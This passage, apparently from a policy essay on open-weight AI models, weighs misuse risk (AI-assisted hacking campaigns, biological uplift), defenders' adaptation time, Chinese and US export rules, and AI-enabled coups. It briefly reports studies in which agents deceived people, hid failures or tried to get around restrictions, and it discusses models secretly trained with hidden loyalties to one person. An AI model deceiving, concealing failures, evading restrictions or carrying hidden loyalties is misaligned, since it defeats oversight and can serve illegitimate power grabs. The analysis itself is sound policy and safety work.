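Defenders can adapt by making the usual repairs, which still work, and by using the same models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 defensively in July 2026. The main uncertainties are whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek itself and how many intrusions succeeded. Almost all public information about the campaign comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. On this evidence, AI made a large difference to the campaign, but open weights may have made only a small one.

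A person without laboratory training might use a downloaded model to produce a dangerous virus. The existing risk is what this person could achieve with the internet alone. About one in 15 people in the trial's internet group completed the core sequence, which gives a rough idea of that risk. Existing defences include the difficulty of getting materials and equipment, the checks that many DNA suppliers make on orders, and the filters on closed models.

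Those filters make the comparison different from the one for hacking. If filters such as Anthropic's biology classifier work on novices, a novice in a world without open weights would get little useful help from AI, much like someone in the internet group. The difference between the trial's two groups, somewhere between no increase and a modest one, therefore approximates the marginal risk of open weights for this threat, at least for models of that strength.

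Adapting would be slower than in the hacking case, and there is a lot of uncertainty. The models have improved since the trial, and its volunteers may have been less determined than a terrorist. Experts might benefit in ways that a trial on novices can't detect. If an attack killed enough people, even a small increase in its chance of success could matter more than all the hacking described above.

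### What present misuse can predict

So far, the people recorded misusing AI are state-linked spies, criminals after money, a few lone operators, and people who want sexual images of children. They all had the motive before AI came along. We can reasonably expect the same people to try stronger models, since they have already learned to use the tools.

The misuse observed so far also indicates how quickly attackers take up new models. Soon after the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the technical obstacles to using AI agents for attacks had all but vanished within about two weeks, and predicted a black market in hosted models and harnesses. Four months later this looked partly right, as several groups had adopted ARTEX and someone was selling a commercial edition. But Google first saw ARTEX in late August, around ten weeks after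 GLM-5.2 came out, and the large campaigns came in October, so attackers were slower to change their habits even if the technical obstacles had disappeared quickly.

The steps that still need a human are probably the most useful thing to watch. The operators in these cases picked the targets, supplied stolen keys and intervened when the agents had to make a choice. In the Kaspersky case people also did the original break-in, and the attack stopped for two weeks while they did nothing. Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a person involved. If a model could choose worthwhile targets and break in by itself, attacks would no longer have to wait for people, and their number could grow with the supply of chips.

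All this assumes that the next open-weight models will be at least as useful for crime as current ones, which may be false for hacking. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models, and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release. If these measures work, attackers may find an older model more useful than a newer, generally stronger one.

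The absence of catastrophic attacks tells us surprisingly little. If attacks of some kind happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

e^(−rT).

This falls below 5% only when *rT* exceeds about 3. GPT-4 came out about 3.8 years before the end of 2026, so a record with no catastrophic AI-enabled attack since then rules out rates above about 0.8 a year. It does not rule out one attack every two years, which would be terrible. The rate is also not constant. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the early years provide almost no evidence about the next few.

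One can also infer little from these cases about AI systems that pursue aims of their own. Vapor Panda's agents did what the operator wanted when they attacked a ministry, so the harm they did is not evidence that a much stronger model would rebel. Their obedience does not show that such a model would obey, either. Tests are a little more relevant. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. There was no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control. Such behaviour has to do with how a model was trained, and researchers can study it without observing criminal misuse.

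### Gradual growth or a sudden threshold

If harm grows smoothly with models' ability, small attacks will come before large ones, and the misuse seen so far is a useful guide to what stronger models will make possible. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* takes roughly this view. It predicts that terrorist groups will use commercial models and other widely available tools as opportunities arise, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The hacking campaigns fit this view well, since attackers used old techniques against more targets.

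History gives this view some support, because earlier fears about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction were often exaggerated. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which examines that history of hype, also recalls that the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised senior American officials despite many warnings. The officials were preoccupied with hostile states and did not believe that a group like al-Qaeda could be a serious threat. Past attacks had been modest, so a modest record does not rule out a large attack.

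The argument for a threshold is strongest in biology. *Dark Speculation* takes it from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, but AI could give the skills to people who have the motive. Until a model is good enough to do that, nothing happens, however many people want to attack. Once one is, all of those people can try, and if its weights are public, they can all try at about the same time.

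A simple calculation shows how steady progress can look like a jump. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which have to work, and an attacker completes each with probability *p*. The whole attack succeeds with probability

p^10.

If *p* is 0.5, an attempt's chance of success is about one in a thousand. If *p* rises to 0.8, it is about one in nine. With 20 attempts a year, expected successes rise from one every fifty years to two a year. Someone who counted only successful attacks would see a long quiet period followed by a disaster, which they would have seen coming if they had known how far the failed attempts got.

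The calculation is open to criticism because it treats all steps alike. If AI improves nine of the steps but the tenth, say growing the virus without contaminating it, still succeeds only 5% of the time, the whole attack can succeed at most 5% of the time. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI helps with the hardest step. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from an American think tank that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could help terrorists and other non-state groups acquire biological agents sooner. Text was supposed to be unable to provide that kind of help. The trial found no clear effect of this kind in mid-2025.

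The same analysis breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

This shows how both views could be right about different things, since more propaganda may raise the attempt rate gradually while the success rate stays near zero and then rises quickly. If AI raised each of the three factors by 40%, expected harm would rise by a factor of 2.7, although no single change would look dramatic. According to the analysis, its estimates could be too high or much too low, especially for biology.

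One kind of misuse has already crossed something like a threshold. The number of abuse videos jumped from 13 to 3,440 in a year. Extending the 2024 figure would not have predicted this, but anyone who watched video models improve and knew from the images how many people would want to use them could have foreseen it. Making a video also requires no laboratory, so offenders faced no physical barrier. The jump is therefore a reason to expect similar ones in other purely digital harms, and a weaker reason to expect one in biology.

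Stephen Casper and colleagues have tried to make part of this dispute testable. Their paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. It also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Unlike most warnings in this field, these predictions could be proved wrong by an actual attack.

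An investigation of such an attack could establish whether the attackers used downloaded weights, whether a closed model had refused them first, and which steps they could not have managed without AI. It could also show whether others had tried the same thing and failed. A series of increasingly successful attempts would support the gradual view, while a first success with nothing comparable before it would support a threshold. But we couldn't estimate from one attack how often to expect others, and we can't check predictions about how an attack will happen until there is one. Repeating the laboratory trial with current open-weight models, and with enough people to detect a doubling, would test the biological threshold argument without waiting for an attack.

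## Whether defenders get enough time to prepare

A dangerous model does less harm if defenders have already fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, defenders can use the stronger models first, for example to find software flaws before criminals do. If they keep doing this, open-weight models might remain tolerable throughout the AGI transition, even once they can do things that would be disastrous today. This depends on whether defenders can finish repairs before open-weight models catch up.

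### Future models in a future world

The AI safety researcher Sam Marks made this case in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023) by imagining a world where the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one. Companies and governments use the closed model throughout the economy, partly to watch for attacks, and the open model is too weak to do serious damage without the closed one detecting it. In that world, open models are not what kills people, provided that people can trust the closed model.

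Marks disputes a common argument in AI safety that open release probably leads to extinction and that governments should ban it. The argument is that someone will eventually publish a model so capable that giving it to everyone would threaten humanity "in today's world". Marks objects that the world will have changed by then, and that stronger closed models will probably exist. He asks whether releasing GPT-5's weights would be catastrophic in 2100 if an aligned superintelligence were helping people to colonise Mars.

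Marks is right that how dangerous a model is depends on the conditions around it. But the objection shows only that defences could be ready in time, and someone still has to build them. It also relies heavily on closed models behaving well, which Marks assumes, arguing that anyone who expects misaligned closed models to kill people first should worry about those instead. That is a large assumption after the 2026 tests in which closed models attacked real organisations.

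### Evaluate, disclose, repair, publish

Marks turns the idea into a rule with four steps:

1. Evaluate. Before publication, testers look for serious new harms that the model would make possible. They get everything that its future users will have, including fine-tuning, extra software and access to the best closed model. They might find that it can write fraudulent emails as well as an expert, but to far more people, or that it can guide a layperson through making a new pathogen.
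2. Disclose. The testers report these abilities to the government, an outside monitor or the people at risk.
3. Repair. The developer and others make society robust to the model. They might release a free tool that reliably detects such emails, and close DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders or make them use the best closed model for screening.
4. Publish. Once someone has certified that the repairs are good enough, the developer may release the weights.

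A developer that released a model early would count as a bad actor and might be liable for the damage. Marks thinks Llama 2 probably enabled no significant new harm, so under this rule Meta could have released it at once. Nobody could ever release a model that could explain how to turn rocks and air into a black hole, because no repair would be possible.

Marks borrows the procedure from cryptography. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that nobody has altered a file, it proved this publicly but held back the details, giving users 90 days to switch to another method. In Marks's version for AI, the developer can't set a deadline, so a model that needs ten years of repairs stays private for ten years. The developer also has to share in the repair work.

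Without a deadline, companies that ought to make repairs could put them off indefinitely. Marks suggests fining them. Richard Ngo, who got the idea of a disclosure period from Marks, would instead fix its length, because red tape and special interests could easily prolong an open-ended one. During that period, people could build the model into their defences, perhaps through an online service, before the weights were released. Ngo would require the period only if open models looked likely to catch up with or overtake closed ones.

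A fixed period is easier to run, but no single length suits every danger. Three months may be enough to patch a web browser but is nearly useless for developing a vaccine.

Marks only about half endorses his own proposal. He mainly doubts whether testers would find the dangers, since they have roughly the same tools as the public and there are far fewer of them. A model can also become more dangerous after its weights are published and can no longer be recalled. It might be harmless when combined with today's best closed model but dangerous with the next one, which could come out a few months later.

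One reader objected that the rule would amount to a ban because the list of possible harms is endless, most open developers could not afford the tests, and nobody has a reason to certify that society is ready. Marks replied that the rule would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. That would spare small developers, but it would not shorten the list of harms or give anyone a reason to certify.

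Marks accepts that the rule might turn into a ban if models become catastrophically dangerous before repairs are possible. If progress is slower, the rule requires little more than testing and then publishing. He sees this as an advantage, since people who disagree about the future could accept the same rule. They would still have to agree on who tests the model and who certifies the repairs. Marks leaves both questions open, and most of the disagreement would probably be about them.

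### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time that defenders get an "adaptation buffer". This is a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

Toner argues against nonproliferation, the attempt to indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading. A paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposes to do this by tracking advanced chips, locking up weights and adding safeguards. Toner objects that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. A government can watch the few companies that train the most expensive systems. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox stays dangerous after it becomes cheap, and each year the government would have to watch more people with smaller machines.

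She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because of the traces in the soil. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, the controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

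If AI abilities are going to spread, society has to become harder to hurt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. Much of this adaptation requires no AI. Against hacking, Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure, building the best models into security software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. She is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as sketches.

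Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide release a little, as they already do when they keep frontier models private at first, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier. In the documentation for its Deep Research agent, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun.

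She doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also leaves takeover by AI systems out of her argument, since people have plenty of experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none living with machines more capable than themselves.

### How long people are exposed

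A simple formula shows when a buffer is long enough. Start the clock when a closed model first gains a dangerous ability. Defenders notice after some delay and then begin the repair. Meanwhile, an open model with the same ability arrives after the open lag. The time during which anyone can use the ability against people who have not finished their repairs is

exposed period = repair time + detection delay − open lag,

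or zero if the result is negative. The repair times below are illustrative, and all figures are in months.

| Case | Repair time | Detection delay | Open lag | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Software fix, danger noticed late | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Software fix, closed model stolen at once | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Biological countermeasure | 24 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Biological countermeasure, danger foreseen a year ahead | 24 | −12 | 4 | 8 |
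| Biological countermeasure, two-year lag | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

If the open model arrives after a four-month lag, a software fix that takes three months is ready a month early, but a biological countermeasure that takes two years leaves people exposed for 20 months. Measuring the lag more precisely hardly changes the biological case, because even a seven-month lag would leave people exposed for 17 months.

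The last row shows the lag of about two years that Marks thought realistic in 2023, because Llama 2 was slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which was then 20 months old. A lag that long leaves time to finish even the slow biological repair. Current estimates put the lag at four to seven months, which makes the argument much weaker for biology, though not for software.

Theft gives defenders less time to prepare than publication does. The programmer antirez points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one insider with the wrong goals could leak it. Open models usually come out after testing and after similar models have been available as a service for some time, but a leak gives defenders neither the testing nor the earlier experience with similar models.

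Developers can also waste time that defenders could have used. Suppose a company has a dangerous model for three months before anyone outside hears of it, and an open model follows four months after that. If the company warns defenders on the first day, they get seven months instead of four. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. In August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, so the selected organisations had a head start of about four months.

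The result for software is too optimistic, however, because a fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose the fix comes out in month 3, and every month half of the systems that still lack it get it. The share still exposed in month *t* is then

2^(−(t − 3)).

When the open model arrives in month 4, half of the 100,000 systems are still exposed. In month 9, about 1,600 remain exposed. But if 5% of owners never install anything, at least 5,000 systems stay exposed permanently.

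People who install fixes late are also in more danger than they used to be. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3-Flash turned known flaws into a working attack within hours for about $20. Better models also wouldn't have helped with the unchanged keys on the Greek mail server unless someone had used the models to check the server.

### Why bodies are harder to repair than software

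Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks AI could solve the installation problem too. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) attributes bad security largely to its cost. Companies earn money from new features, while the damage from a flaw often falls on someone else. Hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time staff to install every update. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and repairs, and a small hospital can have virtual security staff working day and night. Later, AI might help prove mathematically that complex programs are free of certain kinds of flaws.

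Barak concludes that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. He admits that attackers may adopt it sooner, and wants governments to put at least as much effort into speeding up defenders as into blocking attackers.

There is another reason for optimism. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once its maker removes one, no attacker can use it against an updated copy. If the defenders' model can find everything that a weaker open model can, a head start could leave attackers with nothing. But different models find different flaws. Suppose an open model could find 20 flaws in a program, and the defenders' stronger model finds each of them with a probability of 95%. The chance that it finds them all is

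0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

Even after defenders search their software with an AI model, attackers would probably still have at least one flaw to exploit. Searching again with other models would improve the defenders' odds, provided the models don't all miss the same flaws. A hospital also has to buy AI staff and trust them to change its systems, and the owners who never install updates may well be the last to do that.

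Barak is less confident about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers must get materials, make the weapon and find a way to spread it without anyone noticing, and such attacks are very rare. Lack of knowledge is probably the biggest obstacle in biology, where many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. Because open models keep improving, Barak doesn't expect companies to be able to block advice on these weapons forever. He sees refusals as a way to "buy time" for DNA screening, early detection of viruses, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment.

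The formula shows that defenders have a lag to use only because closed models refuse dangerous requests. Without refusals, the public would get the dangerous ability on the day a closed model was released, instead of having to wait for an open model. Refusals don't shorten the repair, so governments gain nothing from them unless they start work on countermeasures. Most of these countermeasures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth funding even if no one ever attacks.

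Barak also argues more generally that if intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have much more computing power than bad ones, the good actors can anticipate attacks and find defences that attackers do not know about. This could give defenders the advantage in many contests. The argument is strongest where both sides' work is mainly thinking, as in a search for software flaws. A large computing cluster might design a vaccine within days, but people still have to test, produce and administer it.

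Ngo worries that attack will outpace defence in the long run because, even if infrastructure keeps up, human bodies change very little and are easy to harm, and AI-driven science could produce many new weapons of mass destruction. Ngo thinks people tend to be disproportionately afraid of terrorists, and worries more about a country like North Korea becoming able to kill billions. Open weights could matter to such a country, which has laboratories and trained staff but cannot openly buy American AI services.

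In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. He argues that somebody would have used one, given weak policing, weak global government and billions of people with different motives.

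An invention like that can never be repaired, so the exposed period never ends. Marks's rule would forbid publication forever, but by Toner's argument the ability would keep getting cheaper until someone else could build it. That leaves some form of worldwide surveillance, which Bostrom takes seriously and Toner regards as a reason to be careful with such arguments. Bostrom does not claim to know that a black ball exists, and no one has shown that AI will find one.

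Even if people can't change their bodies to resist a biological attack, they can probably protect themselves to some extent by limiting the pathogens that reach them. Masks, cleaner indoor air, checks on DNA orders and quarantines all work without a vaccine for the particular disease. But they are slow and expensive to set up, so governments would have to begin before an open model can help with such an attack.

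### Which models defenders can use

Better closed models help only the defenders who can use them. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, the safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack, so it had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards were meant to delay attackers, but here they increased the defender's repair time in the formula.

Tse and colleagues add that defenders can inspect open models, adapt them and run them on their own machines, so they can respond faster and depend less on a few companies. As antirez notes, schemes that give selected organisations access to the best models leave out many of the volunteers who maintain free software. Those volunteers then find fewer of the bugs in their software, while determined attackers can get into the same schemes or train an open model further.

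Defenders can also lose access to closed models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Any defender who relied on these models lost them abruptly, which couldn't have happened with models they had downloaded.

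These cases show that defenders need capable models that don't refuse security work and that no one can suddenly take away. They are weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights. A special account for verified defenders would also have solved Hugging Face's problem, if one had been ready. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was months behind the frontier, so an older open model may be enough for much of this work.

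### China's draft export rules

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government can do more than any other to change the open lag. On 16 October 2026, two of its ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The comment period ended on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, still describes the list as a draft whose final scope the government has yet to settle.

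The outright bans would cover AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software flaws, which also have defensive uses, would need only a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The ministries would also require a licence for the weights and other core technology of the largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

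- at least 10^26 computing operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

The largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first threshold, so the threshold of 2 trillion parameters matters more for now. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models had reached it by October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has reached it since. A developer could stay under it by building a slightly smaller model, but that model would still be covered if it made one of the top-ten lists.

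It is unclear whether the proposed rules would stop a company from publishing weights. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry also plans to exempt technology that is already public and to make licences automatic for some exports of open-source AI. Little will change if automatic licences cover models like Kimi, but if officials start refusing licences, people outside China could wait much longer for an open model. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. If so, officials might not refuse licences for the models most useful for crime.

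The exemption also rewards companies that publish before the rules are final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, within weeks of the announcement, though there is no evidence that the exemption was the reason.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that these exports include licensing model weights for use abroad, and that registering is separate from getting an export licence. The proposed exemptions and automatic licences are not yet in force. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies have to register. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release.

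None of this affects the misuse of models that people have already downloaded, such as DeepSeek's or GLM-5.3. The rules could matter a great deal for the AGI transition, because they would let one government decide whether everyone else gets the weights of the strongest Chinese models. They would work only as long as developers elsewhere didn't publish equally good models.

Before the rules were final, Tencent and Moonshot cut their models' hacking abilities and Alibaba withheld its newest Qwen weights. Ding and Anderson report that the new models are also better at defence. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from the training data is a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. The ExploitBench score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the model kept much of its hacking ability.

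Removing a model's hacking skills may reduce misuse a little, but it has almost no effect on the transition, because the model can still do other cognitive work just as well. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights affects both, because it prevents criminals from running the model privately, along with any hospital or foreign government that wanted to avoid depending on Alibaba.

### American policy and the open-weight framework

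The United States has mostly left open-weight models alone. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their strongest models for government review. On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption was a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

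The exemption probably makes little difference to misuse now. A voluntary American programme could not have made Moonshot take part, and the government's own testers at CAISI examine Chinese models anyway, as they did with Kimi K3. If a closed American model already has an ability, defenders can learn of it from that model. The exemption would matter if a dangerous ability appeared first in an open model, because the lag would then be zero and American officials might discover the ability only after everyone else had it. Open models are more likely to gain such an ability first if their developers catch up with the frontier during the transition.

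Other American measures are narrower. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on its trade blacklist by October. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee recommended finding out which Chinese models American organisations use, sharing information about threats and building an American alternative. Sharing information would help defenders most directly, but the recommendations are not law.

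In September, the leading American companies also signed a voluntary agreement with Trump to monitor what their models can do. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they committed to appointing internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent board to meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors could shorten the delay in detecting abilities that first appear inside these companies, if their warnings reach defenders in time.

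The proposal closest to Marks's is a Chinese framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, but should release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red ones. A model's zone depends on who might misuse it, where people will run it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how much harm society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish now can therefore become acceptable once defences have improved, as Marks argued.

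Under the framework, developers should also be stricter with open models than with closed ones, because they lose control of open models once they release them. According to the framework, a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each looks acceptable on its own.

Z.ai, which helped to write the framework, had released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way in August. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems. It then opened the model to more users and finally published the weights. This resembles Marks's four steps, except that the developer decided when the preparations were complete. Anthropic's testers later got past the model's safeguards most of the time. That alone doesn't violate the framework, which allows full release if the risk would be acceptable even without safeguards. But the framework gives no figure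 for acceptable risk and relies on an overall judgement, so a company that wants to launch a product has a lot of discretion.

The framework's main benefit against current misuse is that defenders get warning before a model is published. Its value for the transition is less certain. Under the framework, developers should withhold any model that crosses its red lines for loss of control, but it does not cover how publication might make that danger worse. Developers therefore get little guidance on how much more cautious about loss of control they should be with an open model than with a closed one.

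## Who holds power when AI does most cognitive work

Keeping a model from criminals usually means keeping it from almost everyone else. Suppose a government lets only its own agencies and a few approved companies use any model that could help with a biological weapon. This deprives terrorists of a source of advice, but it also deprives newspapers, opposition parties and small companies of very capable models. That is a nuisance while AI does little of a society's cognitive work, but once AI does most of it, the approved users hold most of the cognitive power.

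### Control and distribution

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak places responses to AI risk on a scale from control to distribution. Control means restricting who can use frontier models, see the research behind them or publish weights. Distribution means giving many people access to AI and letting outsiders see what governments and laboratories do with it. People who fear misuse tend to want more control, and people who fear concentration of power tend to want more distribution. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well. He would keep restrictions narrow and aim them at specific, measurable risks.

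One of Barak's scenarios describes how control could go wrong. People blame AI for job losses, the construction of data centres slows, and companies save their scarce computing power for the customers who pay most. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, partly because it wants the chips for itself. Frontier models are then used only for national security and for building their successors. China stops publishing weights and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Barak offers this as a rough outline of one possible disaster, not a forecast. In this scenario, withdrawing the models might well prevent some terrorism and still contribute to a war that kills far more people.

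AI can be widely distributed without publishing weights, and Barak mostly defends wide access to closed models through a monitored service. He suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer might try a model that can only refuse, but would hesitate to use one that could expose the whole plan. To protect ordinary users' privacy, only AI monitors would read the conversations, under strict rules about what they may report. Barak also argues against reserving the best models for governments and laboratories, because he considers those uses the riskiest of all. In his view, a company that trusts its safeguards enough to let a model train its successor should be able to make that model safe for the public.

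This reply is only partly convincing, because a public service has to withstand many people deliberately trying to break it. Barak accepts that public and closed settings differ, but thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed in closed ones. He works for OpenAI, which sells the kind of access he recommends.

People who own no hardware can use an AI model through a company's service, but the company or its government can end their access, as happened to users of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Nobody can cut off someone who has a model's weights and the chips to run them.

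### A few people hold the power

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

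A simple model gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose a coup needs *n* people and fails if any of them refuses, which each does independently with probability *q*. It then succeeds with probability

(1 − q)^n.

If each participant independently has a 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the coup, then a coup that needs 1,000 people succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that needs 50 succeeds about 60% of the time. The true difference is smaller, because real coups can survive some refusals and people watch each other before deciding. But the number of people a leader depends on still matters a great deal.

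Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that make an AI-enabled coup more likely. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone at a developer might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and an army might later install it without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Their proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

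Barak has a similar worry about elected governments. He imagines a data centre full of AI tax officials who pursue the government's opponents and never leak, protest or resign. Existing laws were written without AI's abilities in mind, such as identifying anonymous people or watching everyone at once. Legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may be unable to restrain a government that acts as fast as AI allows.

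But Barak disagrees with relying on the model to refuse. A model inside a classified system has little information about the outside world and may not be able to tell whether its task is part of a power grab. Armed forces will also want predictable systems and will press developers to remove refusals. Barak thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build AI that decides for itself when to leak state secrets. He would rather give the bodies that oversee government strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could read classified files and then have its memory erased, and officials could not hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents.

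Barak is probably right that refusals can't be the main defence, but they could still help in blatant cases. It takes little context to establish that a model should not help arrest a parliament. The more serious difficulty is that anyone who holds the weights can train this refusal out, as people already do with refusals to write malicious code.

Open weights affect the three conditions differently, though this analysis does not come from Davidson and colleagues. Publishing a model's weights eventually ends exclusive access, but open models trail the frontier by months, and a coup can be over in days. Publication also lets outsiders search the model for secret loyalties, but nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden one, and any loyalty they miss is copied with every download.

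Open weights probably make things worse for the first condition. A dictator who could never build a frontier model, and whom American companies refuse to serve, can download one and train it to obey. Publishing weights can therefore spread power among countries while concentrating it within some of them.

### Many people hold the power

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that open weights could determine whether people enter a world run on AI as free yeomen or corporate serfs. Yeomen farmed their own land, while serfs worked a lord's land under his rules. People who use a closed model are like serfs because the company can change the terms, raise the price or refuse them service. Alexander thinks the other ways to stay free are fewer and harder.

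*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts that there are good reasons not to let a handful of AI companies shape public life, since they are unelected and mainly serve their shareholders. But it distinguishes control over how people use AI from control over how frontier AI develops. Publishing a model spreads control over use widely, because anyone can adapt the model to their own needs. It does much less to spread control over frontier development, which depends on computing power, data and skilled staff. The paper projected that the cost of training a new model would rise from $10–100 million to $1–10 billion.

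Publishing a model can even strengthen its developer, which can easily add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire programmers who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues conclude that open release can contribute to democratic control but can't achieve it alone. They also suggest citizen deliberation on major decisions, democratically chosen boards inside the companies, and regulation.

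Their distinction has held up fairly well. Cursor's makers could turn a downloaded Chinese model into a good programming tool, but the strongest models still come from the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom studied openness in AI before large language models existed. In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), he distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety methods, abilities and goals. He expects openness to have mostly good effects in the short term. He thinks openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly beneficial in the long term, but that openness about code and science could intensify the race to build advanced AI.

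A developer that is ahead can afford to stop and check its system only if the delay costs less than its lead:

time spent on safety < lead over the nearest rival.

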